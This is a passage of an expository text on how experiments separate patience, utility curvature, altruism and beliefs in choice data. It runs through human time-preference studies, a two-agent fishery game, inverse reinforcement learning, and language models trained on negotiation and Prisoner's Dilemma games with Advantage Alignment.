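Experimenters often measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Suppose someone is indifferent between 100 today and 121 in a year. If utility is proportional to money, the yearly discount factor is 100/121 = 0.83. If utility is the square root of money, the discount factor is 10/11 = 0.91. Both utilities fit this choice between dates, but experimenters can distinguish them by offering a choice between gambles. A person with square-root utility is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing.

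In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) gave a sample of Danish adults choices about risk and choices about delayed payment. Assuming that utility is linear in money, they estimated a discount rate of about 25 per cent a year. When they also estimated the curvature of utility, the rate fell to about 10 per cent. Much of the apparent impatience came from people valuing additional money less.

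Treating concave utility as linear makes people look too impatient when the larger payment comes late. In the fishery the larger payment comes early, so the same error makes agents look too patient. If an agent applies a square root to each step's reward, restraint is worth √2/(1 − γ_i) against a partner who always restrains, and taking is worth √3. Restraint is then at least as good as taking if γ_i is 0.184 or more, compared with 1/3 under linear utility. An analyst who assumed linear utility and saw an agent with γ_i = 0.2 restrain would wrongly conclude that its discount factor was at least 1/3.

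### Reasons to restrain

With two agents, motives and beliefs about the other agent enter as well. Suppose agent 2 gives agent 1's reward a weight of w and expects agent 1 to restrain with probability q at each step. While the stock is healthy, agent 1 then receives 3 − q per step on average. Agent 2 values the two policies at

restraint: [2 + w(3 − q)] / (1 − γ_2 q)

taking: 3 + w(3 − q).

Restraint is at least as good if

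γ_2 q [3 + w(3 − q)] ≥ 1.

| Agent 2 | γ_2 | w | q | Left side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and selfish | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.35 | restrains |
| Impatient and altruistic | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | restrains |
| A little of both | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.09 | restrains |
| Patient, selfish and distrustful | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.81 | takes |

Observed restraint shows only that the left side is at least 1, which is one inequality in three unknowns. Observed taking is even less informative, because mutual taking is an equilibrium for every pair of discount factors. Two agents who empty the stock at once may be very patient but each expect the other to take.

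An experimenter can separate the three unknowns by controlling two of them. Let agent 2 play with a computer program that always restrains, and tell agent 2 so, which sets q to 1. Then raise the reward for taking until agent 2 switches. If the program's earnings go to nobody, the switch comes at 2/(1 − γ_2). If they go to another participant, it comes at (2 + 2wγ_2)/(1 − γ_2). Someone who switches at 2.5 in the first case and 3.25 in the second has γ_2 = 0.2 and w = 1.5. (This still assumes linear utility, so it needs a set of gambles as well.)

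In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Reuben and Suetens (2011) compared how the same person behaved when there would be further interaction and when there would not, while controlling for expectations. Someone who cooperates only when there will be further interaction is doing it for later gains, and this was the most common motive. Common resources may bring in motives that are not in the payoff table. In *Averting Depletion in a Two-Player Common Pool Resource Game*, Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues (2024) name being seen and biophilia (a liking for living things), along with the expectation of future encounters.

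### Recovering rewards from several agents

Computer scientists use the name "inverse reinforcement learning" for estimating rewards from behaviour. With several agents, it requires an assumption about how each agent's policy depends on the others' policies. The entry-game estimator took the rival's behaviour directly from the data and assumed that each firm predicted its rival's behaviour correctly. Another approach assumes that the agents choose noisily, as in a quantal response equilibrium.

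The equilibrium assumption affects which agent's patience an analyst can infer from observed behavior. In the fishery's mixed equilibrium, each agent's frequency of restraint depends on the other's patience. An analyst who sees agent 1 restrain two thirds of the time, and believes that both agents are mixing, should therefore infer that agent 2 has a discount factor of 0.5.

Tian and colleagues do not assume that agents play an equilibrium. Their method uses their model of limited reasoning and distorted probabilities, described earlier, to infer agents' rewards from recorded actions. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as whether the agent has reached an exit. The method searches for the feature weights, depth of reasoning and distortion of probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely. In a simulated navigation task, it recovered rewards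 more accurately than a method that treated agents as risk-neutral.

The search does not cover the discount factor or the curvature of utility, so the analyst has to supply both. By the argument with g above, rewards that could take any form could absorb a wrong discount factor. Restricting rewards to a few known features limits this, but a wrong factor may then worsen the fit or distort the other estimates. Allowing for wrong beliefs also makes actions harder to interpret. If agent 1 takes from a healthy stock, it may be impatient and expect restraint, or patient and expect agent 2 to take. A method that estimates both rewards and depth of reasoning needs data from situations where these explanations predict different actions.

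### Language models trained on social dilemmas

A language model starts with tendencies from human text and from later training to be helpful. If it is only given a description of a game, the payoffs are part of that text, and a low score has no consequences for the model. If developers train it further on the game, the payoffs determine which behaviour the training reinforces.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on three two-player games. They used the standard definition of value, with one discount factor for both players. The first game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which had probably appeared in the models' training data, so the researchers removed its name and called the actions A and B.

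In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls in every round. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. Each asks for some quantity of every item, and if they ask for more than there is, they receive shares in proportion to their requests. Suppose there are ten hats, worth 10 each to player 1 and 1 each to player 2, and ten books with the values reversed. Leaving the balls aside, the payoffs are:

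| | Player 2 asks only for books | Player 2 asks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 asks only for hats | 100 and 100 | 50 and 105 |
| Player 1 asks for everything | 105 and 50 | 55 and 55 |

In the third game, Trust-and-Split, the players divide only coins. Private rock-paper-scissors hands determine how much each player values the coins, and the players exchange messages before making their requests. They learn each other's hands after the round, so a player can find out that the other lied.

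Standard training rewarded each model for its own points and treated the other player as part of the environment. In all three games, average rewards fell to the level of mutual greed. If every round had the payoffs in the table, a player who asked for everything would gain 5 once and lose 45 in each later round against a partner who stopped cooperating. This threat makes cooperation an equilibrium for any discount factor of at least 0.1, so impatience need not be the reason for the greed. Training didn't reach this equilibrium because a learner gains from greed as long as its current partner doesn't retaliate, and its update doesn't account for how the partner will change.

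Piche and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without training it on the games. At low reasoning effort, it was so cooperative that the greedy models could exploit it. A player that maximised its stated payoff would stop cooperating with someone who never reciprocates. The model may have been following a norm of generosity, or it may have failed to identify its partner's strategy. The low effort setting makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Developers have since released much stronger models.

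To get cooperation that resists exploitation, the researchers adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is the amount by which it does better than the agent's average from the same state. Ordinary training reinforces an action of agent 1 in proportion to its advantage for agent 1, A_1(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A_1(t) + βγ A_2(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A_1(k), summed over earlier steps k,

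where β sets the strength of the addition. Take β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose an action costs agent 1 an advantage of 0.5 and gives agent 2 an advantage of 1. If agent 1 had an advantage of 1 at the previous step and 0 before that, the total is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, and training reinforces the generous action. If the previous advantage was −1, the total is −1.31, and training discourages it. Agent 1 learns to be generous after things have gone well for it and to withhold generosity after they have gone badly.

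In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models trained this way learned the strategy the researchers consider optimal. In the other games, they cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a greedy learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation.

The derivation gives agent 1 no concern for agent 2. It assumes only that agent 2 tends to choose the actions that are best for itself, so agent 1 can profit by making cooperation the better choice for agent 2. The resulting formula looks as if agent 1 gave agent 2's reward a weight of 0.81 when agent 1 is content and −0.81 when it is aggrieved, and an observer of the finished model might well describe it as having reciprocal preferences. The same behavior therefore fits both a utility that depends on the history and a utility equal to the agent's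 own reward.

### Stated payoffs or learned norms

One can test which description fits a given model by having it play the fishery with a program that always restrains, as in the experiment for people. The model is told the program's policy. The chance that the game continues sets the discount factor, and the program's points count either for another player or for nobody.

| What the model does | γ = 0.2, points count | γ = 0.2, points count for nobody | γ = 0.9, either case |
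|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its stated payoff | takes | takes | restrains |
| Gives the partner's reward a weight of 1.5 | restrains | takes | restrains |
| Values its own restraint at 1 per step | restrains | restrains | restrains |
| Never depletes a shared stock | restrains | restrains | restrains |

Patient players restrain in all four rows, so a test with only patient players could not distinguish the rows. The last two rows differ only in whether a large enough reward makes the model take. At γ = 0.2, a model that values its own restraint at 1 will take once the reward for taking exceeds 3/0.8 = 3.75, while a model with a strict rule will restrain at any reward. A norm that yields to a large enough reward can be written as a utility function, so whether a model follows norms or payoffs is partly a question about the size of b in U_i = r_i + b.

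If a model maximises its stated payoff, its choices should not change when all its points are multiplied by 100, a permanent fixed payment is added or the actions are renamed. If it holds back when the actions are called "share" and "grab" but takes when they are called A and B, the words are affecting its choices and U_i = r_i is false as a description of them. Neutral labels, which Piche and colleagues used in the Prisoner's Dilemma, remove one cue, but a model can still recognise the pattern of payoffs, so unfamiliar games make a better test.

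The model must also be able to do the calculation, which a version with the same numbers and no second player would check. If a model takes at γ = 0.9 when it has the stock to itself, it gives up 17 points of value for no one's benefit, and we can then infer little about its attitude to others from its choices with a partner. A model's explanation of its choice is weaker evidence. The harvester's stated reason in *OpenSocialJax*, that it could rely on the others' cleaning, fits payoff maximisation, but only changing the others' behaviour would show whether its harvesting depended on that reason.

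Greedy models from standard training need the same tests. They have learned to claim everything from partners who did the same, which is a best response to such partners. With a partner that cooperates until someone is greedy, a greedy model would get 105 in the first round with the hats and books and 55 in each later round, instead of 100 every time. A model that stays greedy with that partner is no closer to maximising its stated payoff than one that shares with everybody.
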